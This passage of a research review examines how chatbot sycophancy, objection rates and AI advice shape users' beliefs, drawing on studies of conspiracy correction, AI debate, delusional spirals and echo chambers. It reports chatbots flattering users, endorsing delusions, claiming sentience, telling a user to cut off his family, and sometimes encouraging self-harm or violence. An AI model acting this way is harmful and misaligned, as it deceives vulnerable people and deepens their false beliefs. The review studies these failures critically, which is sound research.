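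How often a chatbot objects can matter more than how persuasive its objections are. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, models challenged the premise of a request for advice in 10% of replies, and humans did so in 40%. If every objection lowered a false belief by 13 points, roughly the effect of a well-supported objection in the second conspiracy experiment, then at these rates users would lower their belief by an average of 1.3 points after consulting a model and 5.2 points after consulting a person.

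Default models probably do better than that on well-known conspiracy theories. A writer for Heterodox Academy, an American association that promotes open debate in universities, simulated users who insisted on implausible claims such as secret water-powered engines or mind control through 5G. Between 3% and 20% of replies offered some validation, depending on the model. A simple instruction might prevent much of this validation. Lee reports that in a Georgia Tech simulation, telling the model not to merely agree cut the number of replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%.

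Conlon and Schwardmann found that a default model reduced errors on tasks with a right answer. This is the best evidence that people learn from objections they did not ask for, though the model's users had no strong convictions to overcome.

Conspiracy theories are also unusually easy for a chatbot to argue against, because so many people have written careful rebuttals of them. A model discussing the moon landings can explain that a horizontal rod along the top held the flag out. It has no comparable fact to offer about whether someone was right to leave a sister off a guest list, and default models object least on questions like this. If corrections work mainly by supplying evidence, a chatbot that objected more often to people's conduct might change fewer minds than the conspiracy experiments suggest. But in the experiments by Cheng's team, critical replies left people feeling less in the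 right than approving ones did, so reasons drawn from the user's own account may sometimes be enough.

### Corrected beliefs without better judgement

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested over a month whether people who are corrected by a chatbot also learn to avoid later mistakes. 67 participants saw news headlines with pictures, half of them real and half AI-generated, and judged which were which. They then discussed each item with a chatbot that could search the web, which argued with them if they were wrong and supported them if they were right. Afterwards they judged new items without help.

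Participants' accuracy rose by 21% on average with the chatbot's help. But when they judged new items alone straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than in week 0, mainly because they missed more of the fakes. Rani and colleagues warn that such help may eventually damage people's ability to detect misinformation.

The study gives good reason to doubt that the conversations taught participants anything, but weaker evidence that they did harm. Participants also judged items alone at the start of each session, before talking to the chatbot, and the researchers found no significant change in those judgements over the month. A loss of skill should have affected them too. Participants may have put in less effort right after a session in which the chatbot had done most of the work, or have grown bored by the fourth week. Each person also judged only four new items at a time.

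The chatbot in this study was almost never wrong, because the researchers had removed the six items it misjudged. Participants therefore had little reason to practise doubting it. Mill thought that people learn how far to trust their own certainty by hearing their opinions disputed, but a month of reliable correction apparently did not teach participants this. Rani and colleagues did not run a month-long comparison with human advisers, though, and a well-informed friend who always supplied the answer might not have taught people much either.

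### Whether correction needs a mind

In the second conspiracy experiment, a chatbot wrote a single message responding to the reader's stated reasons, with no relationship or further exchange. The message had about four fifths of the effect of a full conversation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only minds can correct minds. The chatbot could correct people because its evidence was relevant and did not depend on what they wanted to hear. The evidence in a book does not depend on what a reader wants to hear either, but it cannot be tailored to that reader's reasons.

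The model still relies on other people, because engineers, historians and investigators established the facts it repeated. Costello and Pennycook suggest that people might be just as effective as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence. Hardly anyone can, because believers name many different theories and any one person knows only a small part of the relevant evidence. A model has a clear advantage over Ben on public questions like these, but not on the manager's plans.

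Participants probably checked few of the claims during the conversation, so they had to trust many of them. This trust worked out well because nearly all the claims were true. Benson-Tilsen's argument that nobody is accountable for what a model writes is therefore weaker as an account of how people change their minds, but it still holds as a warning about what happens when the model is wrong.

### The power to mislead

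In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to respond. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost stopped declining, whether they had asked for it or it appeared on the screen unprompted. They gave correct answers about a third as often as people without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled.

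When correct answers earned a reward and wrong ones a penalty, participants followed the AI less and admitted ignorance more often, though still far less often than people without AI did. These experiments show that advice can make people more confident while moving them further from the truth. This can happen without mirroring, because the AI introduced new errors rather than repeating participants' own. The advice was wrong by design, so the experiments don't show that chatbots make people less accurate overall.

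A single persuasive adviser therefore helps people only when it argues for the correct side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) examined debate as an alternative. Their participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific subject. One pair of statements, for example, concerned whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Some participants then read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement. Others questioned a single copy that argued for either the true or the false statement.

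Among participants who read a debate, the share with the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those with a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. We would expect this from an adviser that argues for falsehoods as readily as for truths, because it would mislead about as many people as it corrected. Debate's advantage over the single adviser is uncertain. The percentages imply about 92 people in one group and 80 in the other, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance. The debate group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve.

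Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges, and their results show that a single adviser can both raise and lower accuracy. When Claude Sonnet 4 began with a mistaken general belief, the adviser's input raised its accuracy from 11% to 21%. When it began with a correct one, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75%. People may not respond in the same way, but an experiment that included only judges who were wrong at the start, as the conspiracy experiments did by design, would have missed this drop in accuracy.

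After reading a debate, people's confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right than it was after the wrong advice in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. They were right in 61% of all their judgements, and in 74% of those for which they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Hearing both sides seems to have given people some idea of when they knew the answer.

Some participants then discussed the question in groups of two to four. If correction depends on other people, this should have helped, but accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. The discussions lasted ten minutes at most, and the members of each group had just read the same debate on a subject they knew little about. Unlike Ann and Ben, they had almost no separate evidence to share.

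## What happens over long conversations

Most conversations in these experiments lasted minutes, and the results are averages over hundreds of people. Some researchers think such experiments miss the main danger, which is that a minority of users talk to a chatbot for weeks and become convinced of something false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* cites the case of Torres, a man with no history of mental illness. Within weeks of talking to a chatbot, he believed he was trapped in a false universe and could escape only by unplugging his mind from it. On the chatbot's advice, he cut ties with his family and took more ketamine.

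### The loop between user and chatbot

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop called bidirectional belief amplification. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. In the chatbot version, a user tells the chatbot about a suspicion. The chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so it tends to adopt the suspicion and add to it. The user takes the reply as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and writes a more emphatic message, which shapes the next reply.

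The simulations of rational users contain much the same loop. Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to be strongest in people who form confident beliefs on little evidence, as people with psychosis often do, and in those who have few people to check their ideas with.

In a test of the idea, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played both parts in 300 conversations of ten turns. One copy played employees with different levels of paranoia whose teams had gone to lunch without them. Another played a chatbot in one of six styles, which ranged from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. More paranoid user messages predicted more paranoid replies (regression coefficient 0.45), and more paranoid replies predicted more paranoid user messages (0.37).

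The second result is hard to interpret because the user was also a language model. Language models tend to follow the direction of a conversation, so a simulated user may give in to a chatbot more readily than a person would. Dohnány and colleagues accept that their simulation reveals little about human thinking, and they call many aspects of their account speculative. The first result is better evidence because it concerns how a real chatbot model responds to paranoia, although the researchers had told the model which style to use.

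### What chatbots wrote to people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them through a support group called the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages but the average had 82, so some must have been very long.

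The researchers described 28 behaviours and had a language model mark which appeared in each message. Its marks matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time.

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages |
|---|---|
| Any form of sycophancy | More than 70% |
| Attributed great significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% |
| Summarised what the user had said | 36.3% |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% |
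| Told the user that others admired them | 3.6% |

The first figure probably overstates the problem because it includes summaries, and a good listener also summarises what people say. The second figure is more worrying. Chatbots often went beyond mirroring by rephrasing a user's idea, extending it and then declaring it unique or historic. One told a user that their insight was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

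About half of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light, and about half contained discussions of whether the AI was sentient. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. One started by writing fiction with it and came to believe it was a living version of a character.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages as after other messages. Users who were already attached would be likely both to express romantic interest and to keep talking, so this doesn't show that the chatbot's affection prolonged the conversations.

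Chatbots also often failed to object when users expressed thoughts of harming themselves or others. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm (69 messages), chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts (82 messages), chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two different figures for how often they encouraged violence, a third and 17%.

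These rates describe conversations that had gone wrong. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, and they had no logs from equally heavy users who stayed well. If chatbots tell those users just as often that their ideas are historic, such flattery cannot by itself explain why these 19 people came to harm.

### Four paths of influence

The logs could look like this even if the chatbots had changed nobody's mind. A person who is already becoming delusional might write delusional messages whatever the chatbot replies, and the chatbot might merely echo them. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using 390,447 messages from 19 users, drawn from essentially the same collection of logs. A language model had labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion.

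Their statistical model treats every delusional message as a push that makes later messages more likely to be delusional. The push fades as the conversation goes on:

push after n turns = strength × e^(−λn)

Here λ sets how quickly the push fades, and turns are counted in messages from the speaker receiving the push. The pushes from all earlier messages add up, and the total raises the log odds that the next message will endorse a delusion. Each speaker can influence both themselves and the other, so there are four paths, each with its own strength and rate of fading.

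| Path | Strength | Lost with each turn | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 78% | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 58% | × 1.5 |
| User to their own later messages | 1.01 | 25% | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 24% | × 3.0 |

The last column also reflects how often each speaker endorsed a delusion. Users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots, with only about 1% of it remaining after three turns. The chatbots' effect on users lasted longer, but only about 8% of it remained after three turns. Neither effect would sustain a delusion for long without new delusional messages. The averages for these two paths are too uncertain to say which was larger.

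The chatbots' effect on their own later messages was clearly the largest, and 44% of each effect remained after three turns. Suppose a user claims to have found a pattern in the prime numbers that breaks all encryption, the chatbot agrees, and the user then asks for help writing to a security agency. The request doesn't repeat the claim, but the chatbot's earlier agreement is still in the conversation, so the chatbot is likely to write a letter that presents the discovery as real. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the user has set it in motion.

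Reducing sycophancy might therefore not be enough, because a chatbot that gave no weight to the user's opinion could still prolong a delusion by staying consistent with its own earlier mistake. It would also have to retract that mistake. Sen and Lee's friendly chatbot retracted a mistaken claim without losing people's trust, but nobody had risked their future on that claim.

When Mehta and colleagues removed the path from chatbot to user, their model predicted the messages significantly worse. This is evidence that chatbots do more than echo users, but it doesn't show that they changed what users believed. If a user and a chatbot spend an hour on one delusional topic, both will produce runs of delusional messages, even if neither is influencing the other. The labelling may have added to this pattern. The language model read the three preceding messages along with each one it labelled, so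 it may have been more likely to label a vague reply like "yes, exactly" as delusional if it followed a delusional message.

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the labels contain errors and that only an experiment could determine cause, but they consider it unethical to induce long delusional episodes. Because they modelled only endorsements of delusions, their results don't show what happens to a user's belief when the chatbot objects.

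### Experiments with simulated users

Researchers can run controlled experiments without endangering anyone by having language models play the users. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) based their simulated users on Reddit members. One group was 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling unreal. A comparison group, matched on writing style and other characteristics, came from forums on subjects like cooking and engineering. A language model imitated each person using five of their posts and talked for 34 turns to GPT-5 or to a small model from the Llama or Qwen family.

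The researchers also trained a program to score, from 0 to 1, how closely a message resembled posts from the first set of forums. The scores of simulated users from those forums rose by about 0.02 per turn, while those of the comparison group fell slightly. Scores rose fastest in conversations about whether reality is real. There, the chatbot's replies, often without flattery, kept the user thinking about the question by engaging with it, for instance by remarking that it can be difficult to prove what is real.

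In another test, the chatbot received the user's latest score with every message. The scores fell by nearly 0.02 per turn instead of rising, and the chatbot became more cautious about building on the user's premises. This result is promising because developers could add such a signal to an existing chatbot without retraining it.

However, the score may not measure delusion well. Some of the forums are about depersonalisation, and people with this condition usually know that their sense of unreality is a symptom. A conversation that dwells on such symptoms could score higher without anyone believing anything false. The simulated users were also instructed to imitate people who often wrote about these experiences. It is still unknown whether a real person would become less convinced when the chatbot became more cautious.

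In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) examined whether tests through a programming interface (API) reflect how a chatbot behaves on the website people use. For each model, GPT-4o and GPT-5, they ran 14 conversations of 20 turns through the API and 14 on the website. A language model played a user with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or grand scientific ideas, and two research assistants graded every reply.

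GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions or escalating the drama, through the API as on the ChatGPT website. GPT-5 was somewhat worse on the website, but the difference was smaller. An API test can therefore make a chatbot look more or less dangerous than it is for ordinary users. The results also went out of date quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API. By October, the same API model showed far more helpful than harmful behaviour.

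On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, but GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply. The two models suggested outside help about equally often. GPT-4o suggested it mostly near the start, peaking at the fourth turn, while GPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is presumably better for someone whose condition is getting worse, and an average over the whole conversation would have hidden the difference.

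The exact ratios are uncertain because each condition had 14 conversations and the graders agreed only moderately. The researchers also used temporary chats with no memory of earlier ones, so they could not observe any effects that build up over days.

### Whether newer models still do it

Where the model is known, most of the messages in the real logs came from GPT-4o, so the problem might be mostly historical. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) had newer models write the chatbot's replies in 589 excerpts from the conversations of 18 people who had experienced delusions. The table shows how often these replies contained delusional content, which includes claims of sentience and endorsements of the user's delusions.

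| Who wrote the reply | Replies with delusional content |
|---|---|
| Chatbots in the original logs | 86% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, older than GPT-4o | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% |

Every model did better than the original chatbots, but this comparison is misleading because the researchers had chosen excerpts that showed bad behaviour. Almost any new replies would look better. Even GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, fell from 86% to 50% when it generated new ones. GPT-5.4 did much better than that 50%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 did worse. Safer models were evidently possible by 2026, but newer models were not always safer.

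Longer conversations made the models' behaviour worse. Adding another 100 earlier messages before the excerpt raised the rate of delusional content by about four percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about four. The increase in sycophancy was too small to distinguish from zero. These results roughly fit the study by Jain and colleagues, in which adding even unrelated conversations made some models side with users more.

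The newer models had to continue conversations in which another chatbot had already endorsed the delusion. They might seldom have reached that point on their own, so the rates are weak evidence of how often they would start a spiral. The test is better at measuring whether a model can recover from earlier mistakes, which matters a great deal if chatbots sustain delusions mostly by staying consistent with what they have already said.

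### Selected cases and earlier illness

The strongest reason to doubt these findings is that the people studied came forward because something had gone wrong, and some may have been falling ill anyway. People have also built delusions around radio, television and satellites, which can't respond to a delusion or elaborate on it. A chatbot can, but this doesn't establish that it started the delusion.

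In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm, about half from users and half from relatives, partners and others who knew them. Clinicians who read the reports judged that 55% described delusions. About half of those reports also described a chatbot validating the user's beliefs. The true share could be higher, since people may have left this out.

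Of the reports, 32% included a psychiatric diagnosis from before the episode, and 6% included a psychotic disorder. The first figure is probably too low because the form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses. Only 9% of their reports included one, compared with 55% of the users' own reports. Many of these users therefore seem to have had an earlier mental illness, but few had a psychotic disorder. Nobody verified the diagnoses, and a first episode of psychosis can begin without a chatbot.

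In the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released its unusually sycophantic GPT-4o update and gave ChatGPT a memory that carried over between chats. The timing fits the idea that these changes made things worse. But growing chatbot use could also explain the pattern, as could the survey's opening in August 2025, when recent episodes would have been freshest in people's minds.

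Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, distinguish between chatbots that worsen an existing illness and chatbots that set off delusions in someone who was healthy. They conclude that no reported case establishes that a chatbot caused a delusion. Torres, for example, had no psychiatric history, but he was taking ketamine, which can itself make the world seem unreal.

If the people affected were vulnerable before they started using chatbots, then chatbots are less likely to endanger users in general, but they may still harm those who are vulnerable. Someone starting to form a delusion especially needs people who will question it. A chatbot that endorses the delusion, or advises the user to avoid their family, could make a passing idea last.

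The studies also have overlapping sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The three analyses of chat logs draw largely on the same people, many of whom came through the Human Line Project. The 185 reports came from a survey on that group's website, and the group is also the source of a widely quoted count of almost 300 cases.

### How common these cases are

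OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) calculates that this is roughly 560,000 of 800 million weekly users, and notes that the figure doesn't separate delusions associated with AI from other psychosis. In a group that large, many people would have such symptoms in any week even if chatbots did not exist. The estimate may also miss people whose delusion looks like ordinary enthusiasm for a theory.

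Augustin and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, in which fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The rate was higher in conversations about relationships and personal life. The Claude figure counts conversations and OpenAI's counts people, so they can't be compared directly. The Claude figure also measures the potential for distortion, not whether users became deluded.

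Severe cases appear to be rare as a share of all use, but with hundreds of millions of users, even a very small share is a large number of people. Researchers can't yet estimate the risk from heavy use because nobody has counted how many people talk to chatbots for hours a day and stay well.

### Trials that last for weeks

The closest thing to a long-term experiment on belief is the three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which studied a cross-section of 1,364 American adults. Three groups had 12 conversations each with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. A fourth group used no chatbot for the study.

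Certainty in the sycophantic group stayed flat or declined slightly from session to session, which suggests that agreement did not make people steadily surer of themselves. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but not significantly more than those who used the neutral one. After three weeks, the sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ in intellectual humility or in how favourably people compared themselves with the average person. Rathje and colleagues had found an effect on these self-comparisons after a single political conversation.

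This is fairly good evidence that three weeks of flattery do not make most people increasingly certain of their views in general. But it is a weak test of the loop that Dohnány and colleagues describe, because the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations and participants did not have to return to the same subject. A participant and the chatbot could build on an idea for at most 20 turns before the chatbot started afresh.

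The trial was also too small to detect rare harm. Even if chatbots had caused every case in OpenAI's estimate, only about one user in 1,400 would be affected, and a group of about 340 people would most likely contain none. Researchers would need about 14,000 people in a group to expect ten cases, and they would have to stop the experiment for anyone who became ill.

A smaller trial could still show whether milder false confirmation builds up, if the chatbot kept its memory and participants rated the same belief every week. No published trial seems to have done this. The conspiracy experiments followed particular beliefs for two months, but the chatbot had argued against them.

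## Whether people choose agreeing chatbots and hear less disagreement

Even a weak effect of flattery could accumulate if people prefer chatbots that flatter them and stop consulting anyone who would disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for a chatbot more sycophantic than the default model, but they did not offer people a less sycophantic one. Naveed and Fain (2026) offered that option in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*.

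### What people like and what they choose

Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, four personalities. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence. They told two sycophantic versions to validate the user, and told the stronger of these never to say that the user was wrong. The default version had no added instructions. The researchers first asked each version about common misconceptions and repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong answer. Then 200 people in the United States each talked with one version about three proposals: stricter moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics.

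| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Discussions after which an opinion was stronger | Discussions after which confidence was lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Default | 59.6% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version 0.7 to 0.8 points less respectful than the others and about half a point less satisfying. They also trusted it half a point less than the default. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default, so people seem to like a chatbot more as its sycophancy rises to the default level, but not beyond that.

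The objective version also most often left people less sure of their opinion, in about one discussion in seven, compared with one in 28 for the default. The difference across the four versions narrowly missed significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of tests (p = .056). If the pattern is real, people most dislike the chatbot that is most likely to make them doubt their opinion. All four versions changed people's opinions about equally often.

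Participants may have disliked the objective version's manner more than its disagreement. Its instructions also called for direct, short answers without unnecessary praise, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of manner from that of disagreement. A developer could fix a brusque manner fairly easily, but a dislike of disagreement itself would be harder to address. Participants also didn't knowingly prefer wrong answers, since they never saw the accuracy test and had few chances to catch a mistake in opinions about a four-day week.

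In a second study, 198 people revised emails using feedback from either an objective or a default version of a chatbot. The study found no difference in quality between the two groups' final drafts, although users of the objective version did more work, adding about 15 words to their emails compared with about 9 for users of the default version.

People's ratings of chatbots can also differ from their choices. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people described a personal problem and talked briefly to three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When they picked one to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the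 most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot more often said its advice was the most objective.

This result may not contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's, because the alternatives were different. The researchers here used a second model to remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies, so nobody could choose an ordinary default model. The agreeing chatbots that people trusted and preferred in the experiments by Cheng's team, and saw as unbiased in those by Rathje and colleagues, were also compared with critical ones. All of these results are compatible with people's liking for agreement leveling off near the amount a default model gives. The subject probably matters too, since someone describing a failing friendship may want comfort more than someone dividing $3 does.

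High ratings are weak evidence that a conversation helped the user. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites an analysis in which users gave higher ratings than usual to conversations that could move them towards false beliefs or actions that conflict with their own values.

### Whether conversation narrows what people look for

What users ask also affects how much disagreement they hear. In *Generative Echo Chamber*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 Americans research universal health care, student debt or federal funding for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities. Some used a web search engine and others used a GPT-4 chatbot. Both systems drew on the same balanced collection of 47 articles per topic.

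The researchers took the share of each person's queries that favoured their existing view and subtracted the share that went against it. The difference was 1.5% for web search and about 15% for the chatbot. People asked about three and a half questions each, so the chatbot drew roughly one extra one-sided question for every two people. Showing the chatbot's sources made no difference. People may ask a chatbot more one-sided questions partly because they write to it as they would to a person and include their opinions. One participant complained to it about greedy colleges and asked whether that wasn't the real issue. Such a message also gives a sycophantic model a clear opinion to agree with.

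The one-sided questions did not lead to more extreme attitudes or more one-sided essays. But chatbot users later favoured a new article on their own side over one on the other side more strongly than web users did. The gap in agreement between the two articles was about 1.8 points on a five-point scale for chatbot users, compared with 0.8 for web users.

Chatbot users and web users may have differed less in what they read than in what they asked. Web users selected later, when they chose which results to open, and 58% of the partisan articles they clicked on supported their view. Of the time chatbot users spent reading replies that took a side, 60% went to replies that supported their view. Clicks and reading time aren't equivalent, but these figures give little reason to think that web users read a much more balanced selection.

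A slanted chatbot had a larger effect on the questions people asked. In a second experiment, the net share of one-sided queries was 43% among people whose chatbot agreed with them and 12% among people whose chatbot opposed them. An agreeing chatbot therefore seems to encourage one-sided questions as well as give one-sided answers. The share with a neutral chatbot was 16%, so opposition did little to broaden people's questions. But the neutral group came from the first experiment, which makes comparisons with it less reliable than the comparison between the two slanted chatbots.

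People may search more narrowly with a chatbot even when they have no opinion to defend. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search* (2026), people looking for live events with a chatbot searched an average of 1.10 of three categories (music, sport, and arts and theatre), compared with 1.87 for people using ordinary filters and 1.62 for people with both. Filters show people the options, whereas chatbot users have to think of them. If this is the cause, a chatbot could broaden searches by suggesting what else to ask, without becoming less agreeable.

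*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) found that news readers encountered a broader range of topics, and had more information in common with each other, when an AI answer appeared above the ordinary search results. Clicks on ordinary results fell by 21 percentage points, but clicks on the sources the answer cited rose by 14. This is the opposite of what the chat experiments found, possibly because the answer came unprompted, before readers had said what they thought. The study also measured variety of topics, and someone can read about many topics from a single point of view.

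A chatbot that starts out disagreeing with a user may not keep disagreeing. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people discussed a debate motion with a chatbot whose position began almost 3.5 points from theirs on a five-point scale. By the end, the gap had halved. The chatbot had moved 1.2 points more than in a control group that only read fixed statements, while people had moved 0.12 points more, which was not significant. These users heard less disagreement as the discussion went on, although they had conceded almost nothing.

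### What the conversation replaces

The audit in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that humans clearly objected in 19% of replies to requests for advice, while GPT-5 did so in 4%. At those rates, someone who takes 100 problems to GPT-5 would hear about four objections. That is roughly 15 fewer than if they had taken all 100 to other people, but four more than if they had told nobody.

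The two effects cancel out if 21 of the 100 chatbot conversations replace a conversation with a person, since 19% of 21 is four. With the other models in the audit, the figure ranges from about 11 to 37. If friends object half as often as the people in the audit, the figure for GPT-5 doubles to 42. So people hear less disagreement only if chatbots replace a fair number of human conversations, though not necessarily most of them.

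Nobody seems to have measured how many conversations with other people these chatbots replace. The closest evidence comes from the three-week trial of sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. Participants generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), but spent no less time with other people.

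Time spent with friends may be the wrong measure, because people can see their friends as often as before but stop bringing up the problem. In a related experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people feel more strongly that they had talked their problem through enough, and made them expect to need more effort to get a friend, partner or relative to understand it. Both effects were small, at 0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations, and the researchers did not check whether people later talked to someone close to them about the problem. Both studies compared sycophantic chatbots with neutral ones, so they can't show how much chatbot use in general displaces friends.

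A friend whom a chatbot replaces may not have offered much criticism either. When the same team asked 228 people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem, people valued understanding and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI. They valued information and new perspectives about equally from both. This suggests that many people go to their friends for support, and a supportive friend may not correct their mistakes.

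Using a chatbot instead of a search engine seems to do little harm, at least to people's factual knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters* estimates that 13% of eligible British voters used chatbots for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election. In its experiments, 2,858 people researched political issues such as immigration and vaccines with either a chatbot or a search engine. Their belief in true claims rose and their belief in false ones fell, and the changes were almost the same size in both groups. This held even when the chatbots had instructions to be more persuasive. However, the sessions were short, and the claims had right answers, the kind of claims on which chatbots mirror their users least.

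### How a population could lock in a false belief

Chatbots could also reduce disagreement by making people's views more alike. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible feedback loop. Developers train a model on what people write and prefer, and people who consult the model adopt some of what it tells them. Developers then train the next version on these people's writing and preferences, treating the model's own influence as new evidence of what people think. With each cycle, rare views become rarer as common ones spread. Lock-in occurs when a belief becomes so dominant and so confidently held that contrary evidence hardly affects it.

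In their mathematical version, N − 1 people and one model estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone keeps making observations, each with some random error. The model gives each person's view a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the model's view a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's view as much as one's own. Lock-in occurs if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side shows how much evidence returns to people after one pass through the model. Suppose 100 people have made one observation each and both weights are 12%. The model collects 100 × 0.12, or 12 observations' worth of evidence. Each person weights that at 12% and gains 1.44 observations' worth of confidence, partly from their own observation. On the next pass, the 1.44 grows to 2.07. The table compares this case with one where both weights are 8%.

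| Trips to the model and back | Evidence returned, weights of 12% | Evidence returned, weights of 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 2.07 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 6.19 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 38.3 | 0.01 |

With weights of 12%, the echo of the early observations grows so fast that new ones, which arrive at a steady rate, stop mattering. With weights of 8%, the echo fades and new evidence eventually leads everyone to the truth. The mistake is the same one Ann made when she counted her chatbot as a second witness. Slight trust is enough to cause lock-in in a large population, whereas with one person and one model, at least one of them must give the other's beliefs more weight than its own.

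The formula implies that lock-in is almost inevitable for a chatbot with millions of users only if the model adds up its users' views as separate pieces of evidence. If training works more like averaging, each user's weight shrinks as the number of users grows, so that number stops mattering. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. They also say that both fact-checking and the abilities models acquire without human data would work against lock-in.

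"False" here means not exactly right. According to the theorem, people never settle on exactly the right value, but they could settle close to it. In the model, early observations largely determine where they end up. Errors in those observations mostly cancel out if they are independent, but not if everyone starts with the same misconception.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, with starting opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Each copy repeatedly consulted an "authority", the same model summarising everyone's opinions. On all four topics, such as whether population decline benefits future generations, the group converged on a view near one end of the scale. However, the copies received no new evidence, and copies of one model may converge more readily than people do. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion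 in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) found that networks of language models ended up less polarised when told to express the group's likely consensus than when told to give their own opinion.

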